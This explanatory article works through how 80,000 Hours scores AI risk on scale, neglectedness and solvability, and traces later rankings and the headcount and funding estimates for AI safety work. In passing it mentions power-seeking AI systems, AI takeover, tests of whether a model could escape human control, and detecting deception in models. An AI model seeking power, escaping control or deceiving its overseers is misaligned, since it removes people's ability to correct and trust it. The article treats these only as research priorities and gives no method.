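# How 80,000 Hours scores AI risk on scale, neglectedness and solvability

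## How does 80,000 Hours turn a world problem into a score?

80,000 Hours is a nonprofit that gives free advice on how to do good with a career. Its name is the number of hours in a typical working life, at 40 hours a week, 50 weeks a year, for 40 years. Ben Todd and William MacAskill started it in 2011 as they were finishing at Oxford. The advice is mainly for people aged 18 to 45 in English-speaking countries who have some choice over what they work on. Much of it depends on which of the world's problems would benefit most from one more person working on it.

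80,000 Hours publishes problem profiles, articles in which it assesses one world problem and states how strongly it recommends working on it. From the mid-2010s it also scored problems on scale (how much better the world would be if the whole problem were solved), neglectedness (how few people or dollars already go to it) and solvability, which other writers call tractability (the share of the problem that doubling the effort would be expected to solve). It added the three scores to get a total. Risk from AI has ranked first since 2016, and 80,000 Hours (2026) now concentrates on the dangers of advanced AI.

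### Where the three factors came from

The factors predate the scores. In 2013 Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, was running a project named GiveWell Labs to find fields that large donors should enter. In *Refining the Goals of GiveWell Labs*, Karnofsky (2013) looked for causes that combined humanitarian significance, tractability and "room for more philanthropy", meaning that other funders had put in too little. GiveWell Labs later became Open Philanthropy and is now Coefficient Giving (editor's note to Karnofsky, 2013, *GiveWell Labs Update (September 2013)*). Coefficient Giving is the main funder of 80,000 Hours.

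That December, *A framework for strategically selecting a cause* (Todd, 2013) adapted the list for people choosing careers. It described a good cause as important, tractable and uncrowded, but did not score causes. 80,000 Hours argued against starting with a detailed estimate because little data existed for comparing causes, and a model built too early could hide whatever was hard to count. 80,000 Hours' *Yardsticks* (2014) then addressed how to measure size. A yardstick is something measurable that should rise and fall with the good done, as school grades do with learning. The article proposed several, including economic growth and the QALY (quality-adjusted life year, one year of life in full health), but set no rate for converting one into another.

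The algebra came from Owen Cotton-Barratt of Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, whose paper *Estimating cost-effectiveness for problems of unknown difficulty* (2014) modelled research on a problem when nobody knows how hard it is. If z is the money spent on the problem so far, one more dollar has a chance k/z of bringing the solution this year, where k is larger for problems that look easier. If having the solution a year sooner is worth B, the dollar is worth kB/z. B is the scale of the problem, 1/z is its neglectedness and k is its tractability. Cotton-Barratt had not set out to reproduce the three-factor model, and took the match as some evidence that the model was robust.

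He tried a version of the formula on nuclear fusion, using annual spending instead of spending to date. He assumed annual spending of $5 billion, a benefit of $1,000 billion a year, and a 50% chance of success by the time the world had spent a hundred times as much as today. The tractability term is 0.5 divided by the natural logarithm of 100, or about 0.11, so the formula gives $22 of benefit for each extra dollar.

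### The identity

Nobody can look up the good that one extra person would do. 80,000 Hours' *A framework for comparing global problems in terms of expected impact* therefore splits the quantity into three ratios. EA Forum's *ITN framework*, an entry on the discussion site of the effective altruism movement, credits the definitions to Cotton-Barratt and spells them out:

good done / extra person or dollar =
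(good done / share of problem solved) × (share of problem solved / proportional increase in resources) × (proportional increase in resources / extra person or dollar)

Scale is the good done per share of the problem solved. Solvability is the share solved per proportional increase in resources, and neglectedness is the proportional increase in resources that one extra person or dollar brings about. When the three are multiplied, the share solved and the proportional increase cancel, leaving the good done per extra person or dollar.

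Suppose 100 people work on a problem. Adding one more increases the field by 1%, whereas adding one person to a field of 10,000 increases it by 0.01%. If doubling the field of 100 would solve 1% of the problem, the newcomer solves roughly 1% of that 1%, or 0.01% of the problem. The good the newcomer does is that share multiplied by the value of solving the whole problem.

The identity is true whatever numbers go into it, so judgement is needed only in choosing the numbers. Each factor enters exactly once, so nobody can choose to give one more weight than another. Coefficient Giving, where the list of three factors began, uses it more loosely. Its *Strategic Cause Selection* treats the three as criteria to weigh, and the foundation reports that it now puts much more weight on importance than it did a decade ago and somewhat less on tractability.

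### The three tables

80,000 Hours uses logarithmic scores because problems differ so much that raw ratios are awkward to handle. Two points represent a factor of ten. According to 80,000 Hours, the world spends about $300 billion a year on global health and under $100 million on fighting factory farming. That difference of more than 3,000 times becomes about seven points. Logarithms also turn multiplication into addition, so 80,000 Hours adds the three scores where the identity multiplies the three ratios.

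Scale runs from 0 to 16. These are six of the nine rows:

| Scale score | Cut in extinction risk | Added world output, per year | Added income of the poorest 2 billion | QALYs saved, per year | Example |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 10% | – | – | – | End the risk of nuclear war and pandemics |
| 14 | 1% | $100 trillion | $3 trillion | 1 billion | End extreme poverty |
| 12 | 0.1% | $10 trillion | $300 billion | 100 million | Cure cancer |
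| 8 | 0.001% | $100 billion | $3 billion | 1 million | End land-use restrictions in major US cities |
| 4 | 0.00001% | $1 billion | $30 million | 10,000 | Identify all risky asteroids |
| 0 | 0.0000001% | $10 million | $300,000 | 100 | Save three lives |

Each row lists outcomes that 80,000 Hours treats as equally valuable. Reducing the risk of extinction by one percentage point counts the same as gaining a billion QALYs a year or adding $100 trillion a year to world output. Dividing the figures in the row shows that one QALY counts the same as $100,000 of world output or $3,000 of income for the poorest, so a dollar of income for the poorest counts as much as about $33 of world output. 80,000 Hours calls these trade-offs extremely uncertain, describes them as its own considered judgement and acknowledges that it does not fully explain its reasoning.

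The extinction column matters most for AI. It rests partly on longtermism, which 80,000 Hours' *How we rank the world’s most pressing problems (and why)* defines as the view that helping future generations should be a key moral priority. Longtermism leads readily to concern about existential risk, the risk of human extinction or of an equally permanent loss of humanity's future potential. Some of the exchange rate can be justified without longtermism. If we assume that the roughly 8 billion people alive each have 40 healthy years left, a 1% risk of extinction puts about 3 billion of their QALYs at stake, equal to three years of benefit at a billion QALYs a year. If the yearly benefit lasts longer than that, the rest of the value has to come from people not yet born.

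Neglectedness runs from 0 to 12. (The table's own heading is "Crowdedness Score", though a high number means an empty field.)

| Neglectedness score | Direct spending, per year | Full-time staff | Active supporters |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | $100,000 or less | 1 or fewer | 1,000 or fewer |
| 8 | $10 million | 100 | 100,000 |
| 6 | $100 million | 1,000 | 1 million |
| 4 | $1 billion | 10,000 | 10 million |
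| 2 | $10 billion | 100,000 | 100 million |
| 0 | $100 billion | 1 million | 1 billion |

Solvability has the shortest range. A problem scores 8 if doubling the effort would solve all of it, 6 if it would solve 10%, 4 for 1%, 2 for 0.1% and 0 for 0.01%. The score uses expected value, so a project with a 10% chance of solving the whole problem scores the same as one certain to solve 10% of it. 80,000 Hours thinks solvability is usually the hardest of the three to score, because it requires predicting the future, while the other two mostly measure what already exists.

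### From a total back to one person's impact

Every two points represent a factor of ten, so each table can be written as a formula. 80,000 Hours does not publish the formulas below, which are derived here from the rows of its tables.

- scale = 18 + 2·log₁₀(r), where r is the extinction risk that solving the problem would remove, as a fraction
- neglectedness = 12 − 2·log₁₀(N) for N full-time staff, or 22 − 2·log₁₀(D) for D dollars a year
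- solvability = 8 + 2·log₁₀(f), where f is the fraction of the problem that a doubling would solve

These formulas match the tables. A 1% risk is 10⁻², which gives a scale score of 18 − 4 = 14. A staff of 1,000 gives a neglectedness score of 12 − 6 = 6, and $100 million gives the same score, 22 − 16 = 6. Solving a tenth of the problem gives a solvability score of 8 − 2 = 6. The staff and dollar formulas agree whenever one worker costs $100,000 a year.

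Adding the three, with staff as the measure of resources, gives

total score = 38 + 2·log₁₀(r·f/N)

The quantity in the brackets is the risk removed per extra person, because doubling the field adds N people, who together remove r·f of risk. The formula matches the conversion that 80,000 Hours itself publishes. There, 28 points mean that one extra person cuts existential risk by 0.001%, or 10⁻⁵, and the formula gives 38 − 10 = 28. It also matches the other two published lines (24 points for 0.00001% and 20 points for 0.0000001%) and the parallel column in QALYs, where the formula becomes 16 + 2·log₁₀(QALYs saved per extra person per year) and 28 points correspond to a million.

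Suppose a problem carries a 1% risk of extinction, has 100 people working on it, and would be 1% solved if that number doubled. It would score 14 for scale, 8 for neglectedness and 4 for solvability, for a total of 26. One more person working on it would reduce extinction risk by 0.0001 percentage points, or save the equivalent of 100,000 QALYs a year.

The formula divides the effect of doubling the workforce evenly among the newcomers. 80,000 Hours thinks returns most likely diminish logarithmically, in which case the next person would achieve about 1.44 times that average. Correcting for this would add 0.3 points to the score, far less than the uncertainty in any other part of the exercise. 80,000 Hours advises against relying on the absolute figures and uses the scores to compare problems.

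### Rules for scoring and for reading the result

80,000 Hours counts only direct effort towards neglectedness, meaning work and money intended to solve the problem. Few institutes try to prevent the causes of ageing, for example, yet ordinary biomedical research probably accounts for most of the progress. 80,000 Hours leaves that research out of the neglectedness score because nobody can measure its contribution well. The research affects the solvability score instead, because doubling the deliberate effort achieves less where others have already tried the promising approaches by accident.

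When a problem draws on several kinds of resource, its neglectedness score comes from the column that gives the lowest score. For scale, the column with the largest effect is used instead. 80,000 Hours illustrates the neglectedness rule with a problem that has $10 billion a year and 1,000 full-time staff, which it says should score "4, not 6" because the money dominates. That score is wrong, since the table gives 2 for $10 billion and 4 for $1 billion. The error doesn't affect the rule, but anyone who copied the example would make a problem look ten times as neglected as it is.

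Even obscure problems usually have somebody working on them, so 80,000 Hours assumes that at least $1 million a year is spent on a problem unless a thorough search shows otherwise. This caps the neglectedness score at 10. It also warns that narrow problems score higher than broad ones. For example, malaria will look more pressing than global health as a whole because it is one of the better parts of global health to work on. The scorer has to define the problem the same way for scale and neglectedness, or the ratio between them is meaningless.

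80,000 Hours has "a reasonable level of confidence" that one problem is better to work on than another if it scores at least 4 points higher, which nominally makes it at least 100 times better. It considers a gap of 3 points or less, nominally a difference of up to about 30 times, a close call. It also thinks problems differ by less than the 10,000-fold range its scores imply, partly because a very high score may be a mistake. Readers choosing a problem for themselves can add up to 4 points for personal fit, which the problem profiles leave out.

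### What changed between 2016 and 2017

80,000 Hours' *World problems* archive dates the scored version to April 2016 and lists Robert Wiblin as its author. That version already used two points for a factor of ten. *80,000 Hours focus area recommendations*, a summary on the reference site Effective Altruism Concepts, describes ten areas ranked this way, with AI first. Solvability still had no unit. Scorers chose its number to fit a verbal description, so multiplying the three factors gave only a loose measure of the good done per person.

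In February 2017, *Changes to how 80,000 Hours prioritises the world's problems* (80000_Hours, 2017) fixed the model by redefining solvability as the percentage of a problem that doubling resources could be expected to solve. 80,000 Hours said this made the model "mathematically clean", though the scores remained difficult to assign. One reader asked whether the definition would make problems with very little funding look hopeless, and guessed that the neglectedness score would offset this. Suppose a drug costs $1 billion to develop. If the field spends $1 million a year, doubling that pays for 0.1% of the drug, for a solvability score of 2. At $10 million a year, doubling pays for 1%, for a score of 4, but neglectedness falls from 10 to 8. The sum is 12 in both cases, so a solvability score means little without the neglectedness score.

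In 2017, 80,000 Hours made two other changes to what the scores measured. It stopped trying to count resources that helped a problem by accident, which had proved impractical, and counted only direct effort. It also gave less weight to economic growth in rich countries and added a separate yardstick for growth in poor ones. A problem's total could therefore change between 2016 and 2017 even if nothing about the problem had changed. Wiblin's article was last updated in October 2019, and 80,000 Hours notes in it that the choice of yardsticks no longer fully matches its thinking.

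## What score did AI risk get, and how has its rating changed?

In 2017 AI risk received 15 points out of 16 for scale, 8 out of 12 for neglectedness and 4 out of 8 for solvability, a total of 27. 80,000 Hours still ranks AI first but no longer publishes a score for it.

80,000 Hours' *Which cause is most effective?*, from January 2014, graded eleven causes from 1 to 5 for importance, tractability and uncrowdedness. It had no separate entry for AI, which came under global catastrophic risks, along with asteroids, pandemics and nuclear weapons. 80,000 Hours described its worry about new technologies as "an unusual view we take seriously". Global catastrophic risks got 4 for importance, 2 for tractability and 5 for uncrowdedness. The low grade for tractability reflected doubt about which projects would reduce the risks. Research into priorities and the promotion of effective altruism both did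 better, with 5, 4 and 5. Factory farming got 2, 4 and 4, and global health 2, 5 and 3. These grades only placed causes relative to one another, so their sum doesn't measure how much good one more person would do.

By 2016 AI had its own entry and ranked first on the list of ten areas. According to Effective Altruism Concepts, it was over a thousand times more promising on 80,000 Hours' baseline assumptions than health in the developing world, which came last. The gap was more than six points. 80,000 Hours also offered a quiz in which readers could change the assumptions. It "recommended" only AI, the promotion of effective altruism and prioritisation research, and "sometimes recommended" the other seven areas.

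In a blog post, *Best problems to work on?*, Anders Sandberg, then at the Future of Humanity Institute, plotted 80,000 Hours' scores for the three factors in three dimensions and added a different ranking of his own. Among the existential risks, he put nuclear war first, because its constant probability seemed to outweigh the other risks, then biotechnology, then AI. He thought AI might still come first for a research group like his, which could do something about AI's neglect.

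### How the 27 points add up

The scores come from Wiblin's *Positively shaping the development of artificial intelligence* (2017), which American Security Today reprinted with its scorecard. Wiblin estimated a 1% to 10% risk of a serious catastrophe caused by machine intelligence within 100 years. The scale table gives 14 points for 1% and 16 for 10%, so a score of 15 is halfway between them. Because the scale is logarithmic, 15 points corresponds to the geometric mean, √(1% × 10%), or about 3.2%.

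Annual funding of $10 million gives 8 points for neglectedness. A staff of 100 gives the same score, and Wiblin thought that fewer than 100 people were working directly on the problem. He expected a doubling of effort to reduce the risk by around 1%, which gives 4 for solvability. This is 1% of the risk, so doubling the field would lower a risk of 3.16% to about 3.13%. For one extra person the sum is:

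3.2% × 1% ÷ 100 people ≈ 0.0003%

One more person therefore cuts the risk by about 0.0003 percentage points, or about 1 in 300,000. At 80,000 Hours' exchange rate, that equals about 300,000 QALYs a year.

The total changes little with the size of the risk. Assuming a 1% risk instead of 3.2% lowers it to 26, and assuming 10% raises it to 28. The solvability figure matters more. If doubling the effort removed only 0.1% of the risk, the total would be 25, and if it removed 10%, the total would be 29. Wiblin was optimistic because newcomers could still make the easiest discoveries, recent research had clarified how intelligent systems could go wrong, and a community built now could act later. These are reasons to expect some progress, but they don't show that the figure should be 1% rather than 0.1% or 10%, and Wiblin acknowledged that nobody knew how hard the problem was.

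The scale score of 15 also assumes that "a serious catastrophe" would be as bad as extinction. Wiblin's estimate was for such a catastrophe, while the table's column is for extinction risk or an equivalent loss in the expected value of the future. If only one such catastrophe in ten were as bad as extinction, the scale score would drop to 13 and the total to 25.

AI risk was already becoming less neglected. Wiblin reported spending of $3 million in 2015, which would have scored 9, and $9 million in 2017, which rounds to the 8 he gave. He rated the investigation "medium-depth". Most of the people he named as sources, including Nick Bostrom, Jaan Tallinn and Nate Soares, already worked on AI risk or funded work on it. They knew the field well but were already convinced of its importance.

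### AI beside the other problems

The table below compares AI's published scores from 2017 with scores reconstructed here from figures that 80,000 Hours published later, in different years. The second AI row and the factory farming row use summaries that someone from 80,000 Hours quoted to OmariZi, an EA Forum user. For pandemics, the extinction risk range comes from 80,000 Hours' *Preventing catastrophic pandemics* and the spending from its *Reducing global catastrophic biological risks*. Both nuclear figures are from its *Nuclear weapons*, and the climate figure is from its *Updates to our problem rankings of factory farming, climate change, and more*. The global health figure is the $300 billion in the framework article.

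| Problem | Figures used | Scale | Neglectedness | Solvability | Total if solvability is 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI risk, 2017 (published) | 1–10% risk; $10 million a year | 15 | 8 | 4 | 27 |
| AI risk, later summary | 10% risk; $100 million | 16 | 6 | 4 | 26 |
| Factory farming | 0.01–0.1% of the future's expected value; $10–100 million | 10–12 | 6–8 | – | 20–24 |
| Catastrophic pandemics | 0.01–1% risk; $1 billion | 10–14 | 4 | – | 18–22 |
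| Nuclear weapons | 0.01% risk; $1 billion | 10 | 4 | – | 18 |
| Global health | $300 billion | – | 0 | – | – |
| Climate change | $1.265 trillion | – | 0 | – | – |

The last column assumes that the other problems also score 4 for solvability, as AI does. This has some basis, since 80,000 Hours called AI, factory farming and biological risks all "moderately tractable". It called nuclear security only "somewhat tractable", so the 18 for nuclear security may be too high.

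Nuclear weapons would score lower than AI whatever their solvability score. Even with the maximum of 8, which means that doubling the effort would end the risk, their total would be 22. Pandemics could reach 26, but only with the highest estimate of the risk and the maximum score for solvability. Factory farming comes closest, with 24 at the favourable end of both its ranges. That is two points below the later AI total, and 80,000 Hours treats a gap of three points or less as a close call.

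The neglectedness score for pandemics depends heavily on which spending counts. 80,000 Hours reached $1 billion by discounting a larger sum because it was poorly targeted at the worst biological risks. It also cites an estimate of $130 billion for all spending on preventing and mitigating outbreaks. Using that figure would lower the score from 4 to 0, a hundredfold difference on this scale.

### AI's rating after 2017

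In these reconstructions, factory farming scores at least two points higher than nuclear weapons, yet when OmariZi wrote, 80,000 Hours had nuclear security in its second-highest tier and factory farming below it. 80,000 Hours described AI as a problem where work could have a very large impact, and as somewhat neglected and moderately tractable. It rated factory farming as large impact, moderately neglected and moderately tractable. OmariZi was puzzled that, with these verbal ratings, AI was a top priority and factory farming was well down the list.

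Replying for 80,000 Hours, a respondent whom OmariZi thanked as "Ben" wrote that the ranking was partly an overall judgement call, but that the figures behind the verbal ratings explained most of it. 80,000 Hours put the risk of a severe, even existential catastrophe from AI at something like 10% within 100 years. It estimated that ending factory farming would raise the expected value of the future by between 0.01% and 0.1%. Ben considered the two problems similar on neglectedness and solvability, so the ranking came down to a 100- to 1,000-fold difference in scale, which the verbal ratings had expressed only with the word "very".

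The AI summary that Ben quoted dates from between 2017 and August 2022. Its spending figure is ten times the one in Wiblin's scorecard. *Public explainer on AI as an existential risk*, an EA Forum post, quotes the summary's sentence about the 10% risk. A commenter there objected that 80,000 Hours already had a newer article, presumably Benjamin Hilton's profile, published on 29 August 2022.

Under the rubric, the quoted summary scores 16 for scale, 6 for neglectedness and 4 for solvability, a total of 26. The estimated risk had roughly tripled since 2017, while funding had grown tenfold. If $100 million pays for 1,000 people, one more person cuts the risk by 10% × 1% ÷ 1,000, or 0.0001 percentage points. That is a third of the 2017 figure, so by 80,000 Hours' own arithmetic each additional person had become less valuable, even though it was more worried about AI.

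*Preventing an AI-related catastrophe* (Hilton, 2022) was 80,000 Hours' longest and most detailed profile at the time. Hilton put the risk at around 10%, though experts' figures ranged from 0.5% to well over 50%. He estimated that about $50 million was spent on reducing the worst risks in 2020. He called the problem moderately tractable but didn't estimate the effect of doubling resources. If the old estimate of 1% still held, his figures would give 16 for scale, 6.6 for neglectedness and 4 for solvability, a total of 26.6.

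AI's implied total thus stayed within a point of 27 from 2017 to 2022, but the definition of the risk changed. Wiblin's 1–10% was the chance of a serious catastrophe, the next summary's 10% was the chance of a severe or even existential one, and Hilton's 10% was the chance of an existential catastrophe only. Because the definition narrowed while the figure stayed at 10%, the estimate became more pessimistic.

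80,000 Hours dropped the three-factor summary from its main AI profile in July 2025. The summary box in that profile, *Risks from power-seeking AI systems*, has two entries, an overall view ("highest priority") and the depth of the investigation. The nuclear and pandemic profiles still have entries for scale, neglectedness and solvability. The factors remain in the AI profile's argument. The last of its five main claims is that work on the problem is neglected and tractable. The profile is also narrower than before. It deals with AI systems that seek power for goals of their own, and 80,000 Hours covers other dangers from AI elsewhere, so a new score would not have been comparable with the old 27.

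### Changes to the rest of the list

80,000 Hours dropped its scores for biosecurity earlier. Gregory Lewis of the Future of Humanity Institute wrote the 2020 profile of biological risks, which replaced one from 2016. In it, 80,000 Hours rated the problem as having "very large" potential impact, somewhat neglected and moderately tractable, and the only figure it gave was the $1 billion. Lewis's evidence shows that a scale score would have been hard to defend. In a 2008 survey of experts, the median chance of human extinction from an engineered pandemic by 2100 was 2%, which would score 14.6. The lowest result among the models he reviewed was 0.00016% per century, which would score 6.4. These scores differ by more than eight points, twice the gap 80,000 Hours wants to see before it trusts a ranking.

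In October 2024, 80,000 Hours moved factory farming up among its top problems, roughly level with nuclear weapons, because its judgement of the problem's scale had changed. It cited research by the think tank Rethink Priorities that made very low estimates of farmed animals' capacity to suffer hard to justify. It also gave weight to two doubts about longtermism: whether anything people do now will predictably influence the far future, and whether that future will be good on balance. Neglectedness cannot explain the move, since the new spending estimate of $410 million a year scores about 5, down from 6 to 8 for the earlier range of $10–100 million. AI stayed higher because 80,000 Hours thought its chance of causing an existential catastrophe this century might be a single-digit or even double-digit percentage.

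By contrast, 80,000 Hours moved climate change down to a lower category, alongside global health. The first reason it gave was that climate change had become less neglected, as annual climate finance had nearly doubled from about $640 billion in 2019/20 to $1.265 trillion. But this increase would not have changed the neglectedness score on the old rubric, which gives 0 to anything above $100 billion. Scale better explains the move. Current policies were projected to lead to about 2.7°C of warming by 2100, compared with 3.9°C in projections from 2014, and 80,000 Hours considered climate change much less likely than AI, pandemics or nuclear war to cause extinction.

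The next revision, 80,000 Hours' *Updates to our list of the world's most pressing problems* (2025), dated 26 June, reorganised the list around AI. It added an entry near the top for AI-enabled power grabs, in which a small group uses advanced AI to take or keep extraordinary power. 80,000 Hours thought work on this might matter even more than work on AI takeover, because so few people were doing it, but was unsure how likely or severe such power grabs would be. The revision also moved nuclear weapons from a separate entry into great power conflict.

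80,000 Hours also removed building effective altruism, improving institutional decision-making and global priorities research. It had always found these hard to rank against the problems they were meant to help solve. Effective altruism and priorities research had led the 2014 list and shared the "recommended" tier with AI in 2016, so removing them left AI alone in that tier.

In 2026 80,000 Hours ranks AI systems that seek power first among its core problems and the extreme concentration of power second. Engineered pandemics come third, ahead of conflict between great powers, and factory farming, global health and climate change take the last three places. Its career guide also ranks risks from AI highest. Since deciding in April 2025 to concentrate on the transition to artificial general intelligence, 80,000 Hours has stopped actively investigating issues unrelated to advanced AI, so evidence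 for raising one of them relative to AI would now be less likely to reach the list. It still holds views on these issues from earlier research, such as that people can often do more good on factory farming than on global health or climate change.

### Why the numbers went

80,000 Hours abandoned scores gradually. Biosecurity had a rating in words by early 2020, but that May a student essay, Sadoff's *Artificial Intelligence as an Effective Altruism Cause Area*, still quoted AI's solvability score of 4 out of 8. The essay also gives neglectedness as "7/10", which does not fit a scale that runs to 12. For AI, 80,000 Hours dropped the scores first and the figures behind them more slowly. The summary Ben quoted had a figure for each factor, Hilton had figures for two, and the 2025 summary had none.

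Arden Koehler, 80,000 Hours' website director, explained the change in an EA Forum discussion, *Should 80,000 Hours be more transparent about how they rank*. The discussion took place before October 2024, while climate change was still fifth on the list. Koehler said that the rough calculations behind the scores did not actually drive the organisation's views, and that the results suggested "a misleading sense of precision".

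The second reason was not new, since 80,000 Hours warns in its framework article that different assumptions can greatly change the result and says that it weighs other evidence before settling on a view. The first reason matters more for anyone reading the 2017 scorecard. If the calculations did not drive the ranking, the 27 points reflected a belief that 80,000 Hours held largely on other grounds, and finding a mistake in one of the three scores would not necessarily have moved AI from first place.

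In the process that replaced the scores, Koehler said, she surveyed staff and outside advisers for their personal rankings, discussed the results internally and then decided on the order herself, without a vote or formula. 80,000 Hours does not publish the surveys. Koehler expected her own views to have an outsized influence. She treated the previous list as a starting point, to be revised as new information came in, so the ranking from the years with scores still influences later ones.

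One forum user suggested building a new scoring model from the factors that actually drove the ranking. Koehler was unsure this deserved priority, since 80,000 Hours had only two research staff, and guessed that the new model would give the same false impression of precision. She added that scale, neglectedness and solvability still substantially drive 80,000 Hours' views.

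## How many people and dollars go to AI risk, and who counts?

Somewhere between 1,000 and 10,000 people now work on reducing risks from AI, compared with fewer than 100 in 2017. The range is wide mainly because 80,000 Hours counts different kinds of work in different articles. AI risk scored 8 for neglectedness in 2017 and would score between 4 and 6 with the current numbers.

Most of the published figures come from a few people. The early spending estimates closely match those in *Changes in funding in the AI safety field* (2017), a guest post on the site of AI Impacts, a nonprofit that forecasts progress in AI. Hilton counted people working on AI risk for his 2022 profile and revised the count in *How many people are working (directly) on reducing existential risk from AI?* (Hilton, 2023). Stephen McAleese made the 2025 count in *AI safety field growth analysis 2025* (McAleese, 2025).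 The broader 2026 figures are 80,000 Hours' own, and one appears in *How AI could create the world's biggest problems* (Qureshi, 2026).

| Date | Estimate | What it covers | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2015 | $3 million | Organisations explicitly working to reduce existential risk from superintelligent machines | AI Impacts, Wiblin |
| 2017 | $9 million | Research and action to make machine intelligence safe | Wiblin |
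| 2017 | Fewer than 100 people | Direct work on the same problem | Wiblin |
| 2020 | About $50 million | Reducing the worst risks from AI | Hilton |
| August 2022 | About 300 people | Direct work on preventing an existential catastrophe from AI | Hilton |
| December 2022 | About 400 people | The same, with a better method | Hilton |
| 2025 | About 1,100 people | Technical and non-technical AI safety organisations | McAleese |
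| 2026 | About 1,000 people | AI alignment and control | 80,000 Hours |
| 2026 | "A few thousand" people | The most important challenges from advanced AI | Qureshi |
| 2026 | Fewer than 10,000 people | Reducing risks from AI worldwide | 80,000 Hours |
| 2026 | Up to about $1 billion | Government and grant funding for alignment and control | 80,000 Hours |

### From 300 people to 400

For the 2022 profile, Hilton used AI Watch, a database of organisations in the field and their staff. He judged what share of each organisation's listed employees worked directly on reducing existential risk from AI. This gave a total of about 300 people, roughly two-thirds of them in technical research. His 90% interval ran from 100 people, which scores 8 points on the rubric, to 1,500, which scores 5.6. He warned that the count would be too low if AI Watch had missed organisations, and too high if it listed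 people twice or still included people who had left.

That estimate took three or four hours. Hilton then spent about two days on a new one, combining his AI Watch count with adapted versions of two others, one by Gavin Leech and an earlier one by McAleese. On 19 December 2022 he raised the figure to 400, with an interval of 200 to 1,000. He attributed the change to a better estimate, not to growth in the field. The last row below is this report's own calculation.

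| Basis | Technical safety (90% interval) | Governance and strategy (90% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| AI Watch | 196 (76–536) | 151 (51–359) |
| Leech, adapted | 580 (125–1,848) | 100 (48–268) |
| McAleese, adapted | 267 (110–552) | 81 (36–193) |
| Geometric mean | 312 | 107 |

The two means add up to 419, close to Hilton's rounded 400, and are consistent with his statement that three-quarters of the people did technical work. The three counts are fairly similar except for Leech's technical figure, which is two to three times the others. This may be partly because Leech's method counts a share of academic computer science.

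Hilton kept the definition strict to match 80,000 Hours' rule that only direct effort counts. He excluded people still training for a job in the field, and engineers whose systems might help safety research but were built mainly for something else. He also left out most work on AI ethics and on everyday AI safety, even though some of it probably reduces existential risk. People trying to improve institutions, prevent great power conflict or build effective altruism didn't count either.

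Counting support staff would change the total more than counting any of these other groups whose size Hilton estimated. He estimated that about 800 more people worked in complementary roles such as operations, though his interval ran from 2 to 2,357. Including them would have brought the 2022 total to 1,200, more than McAleese counted three years later.

80,000 Hours has not updated all its articles with the revision. Its current profile of power-seeking AI still compares the 2025 total with 300 people in 2022, which makes the field look 3.7 times as large as it was then. Using the revised estimate of 400 people, it is 2.75 times as large.

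### The 2025 count

McAleese listed 67 active organisations doing technical AI safety work and estimated that they had 604 full-time equivalents (two half-time researchers count as one). He estimated that another 49 organisations, working on policy, governance and advocacy, had about 500. For each organisation, he looked at the team page, LinkedIn and published work, then made what he called "an intuitive guess".

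McAleese reported annual growth of 24% in the number of technical organisations, 21% in their staff and about 30% on the non-technical side. The staff growth rate is probably too low because he assumed that every organisation had always been its present size. Google DeepMind, which he credited with 30 safety staff in 2025, is therefore also counted as having 30 in 2010, the year it was founded. When a reader recalled at most 30 people in the whole field in 2015, McAleese agreed that his figure of about 50 was too high. For the non-technical side, he fitted a straight line, which doesn't have a constant percentage growth rate.

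In 2022, McAleese estimated that there were 300 technical and 100 non-technical staff. His 2025 estimates were 604 and 500, which implies annual growth of 26% for technical staff and 71% for non-technical staff. These rates are too high if some of the organisations he added in 2025 already existed in 2022.

The count may also be low. One reader noticed that McAleese's revisions kept raising his figures for past years, and suggested that he was missing enough people for the true number of technical researchers to be 50–100% higher. McAleese agreed that he had added organisations, but some of the increase came from his new assumption about past staffing. Other readers found his numbers for Anthropic and Google DeepMind surprisingly small. He had included only teams working full-time on safety or interpretability (the study of how AI systems work inside), and he accepted that many other employees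 might spend part of their time on safety. He had also made at least one error that raised the count, listing Apart Research twice, with 10 and 40 staff, and said he would remove the duplicate.

### Three figures for 2026

80,000 Hours derives its figure of about 1,000 people working on alignment and control from McAleese's total of 1,100, but almost half of those 1,100 work on policy, governance or advocacy. 80,000 Hours calls the people it counts researchers, which suggests that it means technical research. If so, McAleese's count supports a figure of about 600.

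80,000 Hours thinks McAleese's estimate of 1,100 people is too low for AI risk as a whole, because it includes only organisations that explicitly brand themselves as working on AI safety. 80,000 Hours' own estimate of a few thousand covers more employers and more problems, such as the use of AI to seize power. Ben Todd gives a similar range for misalignment alone. He told a reader of his newsletter that he was confident the number was "thousands rather than tens of thousands", and that 80,000 Hours had commissioned newer estimates from a skilled forecaster but had not published them.

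The figure of 10,000 people is an upper limit, and 80,000 Hours uses it to show that the field is small compared with climate change and global health. 80,000 Hours notes that the World Health Organization has more than 8,000 employees and that the Nature Conservancy, a single environmental charity, has 3,000 to 4,000.

### Whose money counts

In 2014 two organisations, the Future of Humanity Institute and the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, did almost all the work on AI safety, for $1.75 million. By 2016, according to AI Impacts, more than 50 organisations had programmes and spending was about $6.6 million. The AI Impacts article forecasts $10.5 million for 2017 but calls this a very loose guess. *An overview of the AI safety funding situation* reports the same article's figure as about $9 million, the amount Wiblin used. The difference is too small to affect his score.

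These early figures included safety researchers at AI companies, at roughly $300,000 each for salary, overheads and computing. A researcher who moved from a lightly funded nonprofit to OpenAI could cost about ten times as much without doing ten times the work. If a whole field made that move, its neglectedness score would fall by two points in the spending column and stay the same in the staff column.

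The $1 billion figure for 2026 has a different scope. It covers only government and grant funding, so it excludes what AI companies spend on their own safety teams. 80,000 Hours gives the figure as an order of magnitude and deliberately uses a high estimate. It does not say how much comes from Coefficient Giving, other foundations or governments.

The direct-effort rule applies differently to each kind of funder:

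- **Foundations.** Grants from Coefficient Giving and others for research on preventing an AI catastrophe count in full. Grants to build effective altruism would not count under Hilton's rules, even if some of the people they attract later work on AI.
- **Government AI safety and security institutes.** Tests of whether a model could escape human control count. Work on bias or ordinary reliability does not, so only part of an institute's budget belongs in the total.
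- **AI companies.** A team studying how to detect deception in future models counts. The hard cases are methods that also improve the product. For example, 80,000 Hours lists reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people rate a model's answers and developers train it on the ratings, as a safety technique. But companies would use it anyway, because it makes chatbots more useful.

Dividing the $1 billion by McAleese's headcount of 1,100 gives about $900,000 per person, three times what AI Impacts assumed for company researchers in 2017. At $300,000 each, 1,100 people would cost $330 million, which gives a neglectedness score of 5. At the rubric's rate of $100,000 each, they would cost $110 million, which gives a score of 5.9. Either the $1 billion is well above what the field spends, which 80,000 Hours allows is possible, or it includes spending on many people and much computing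 that McAleese did not count.

### Safety spending against capabilities spending

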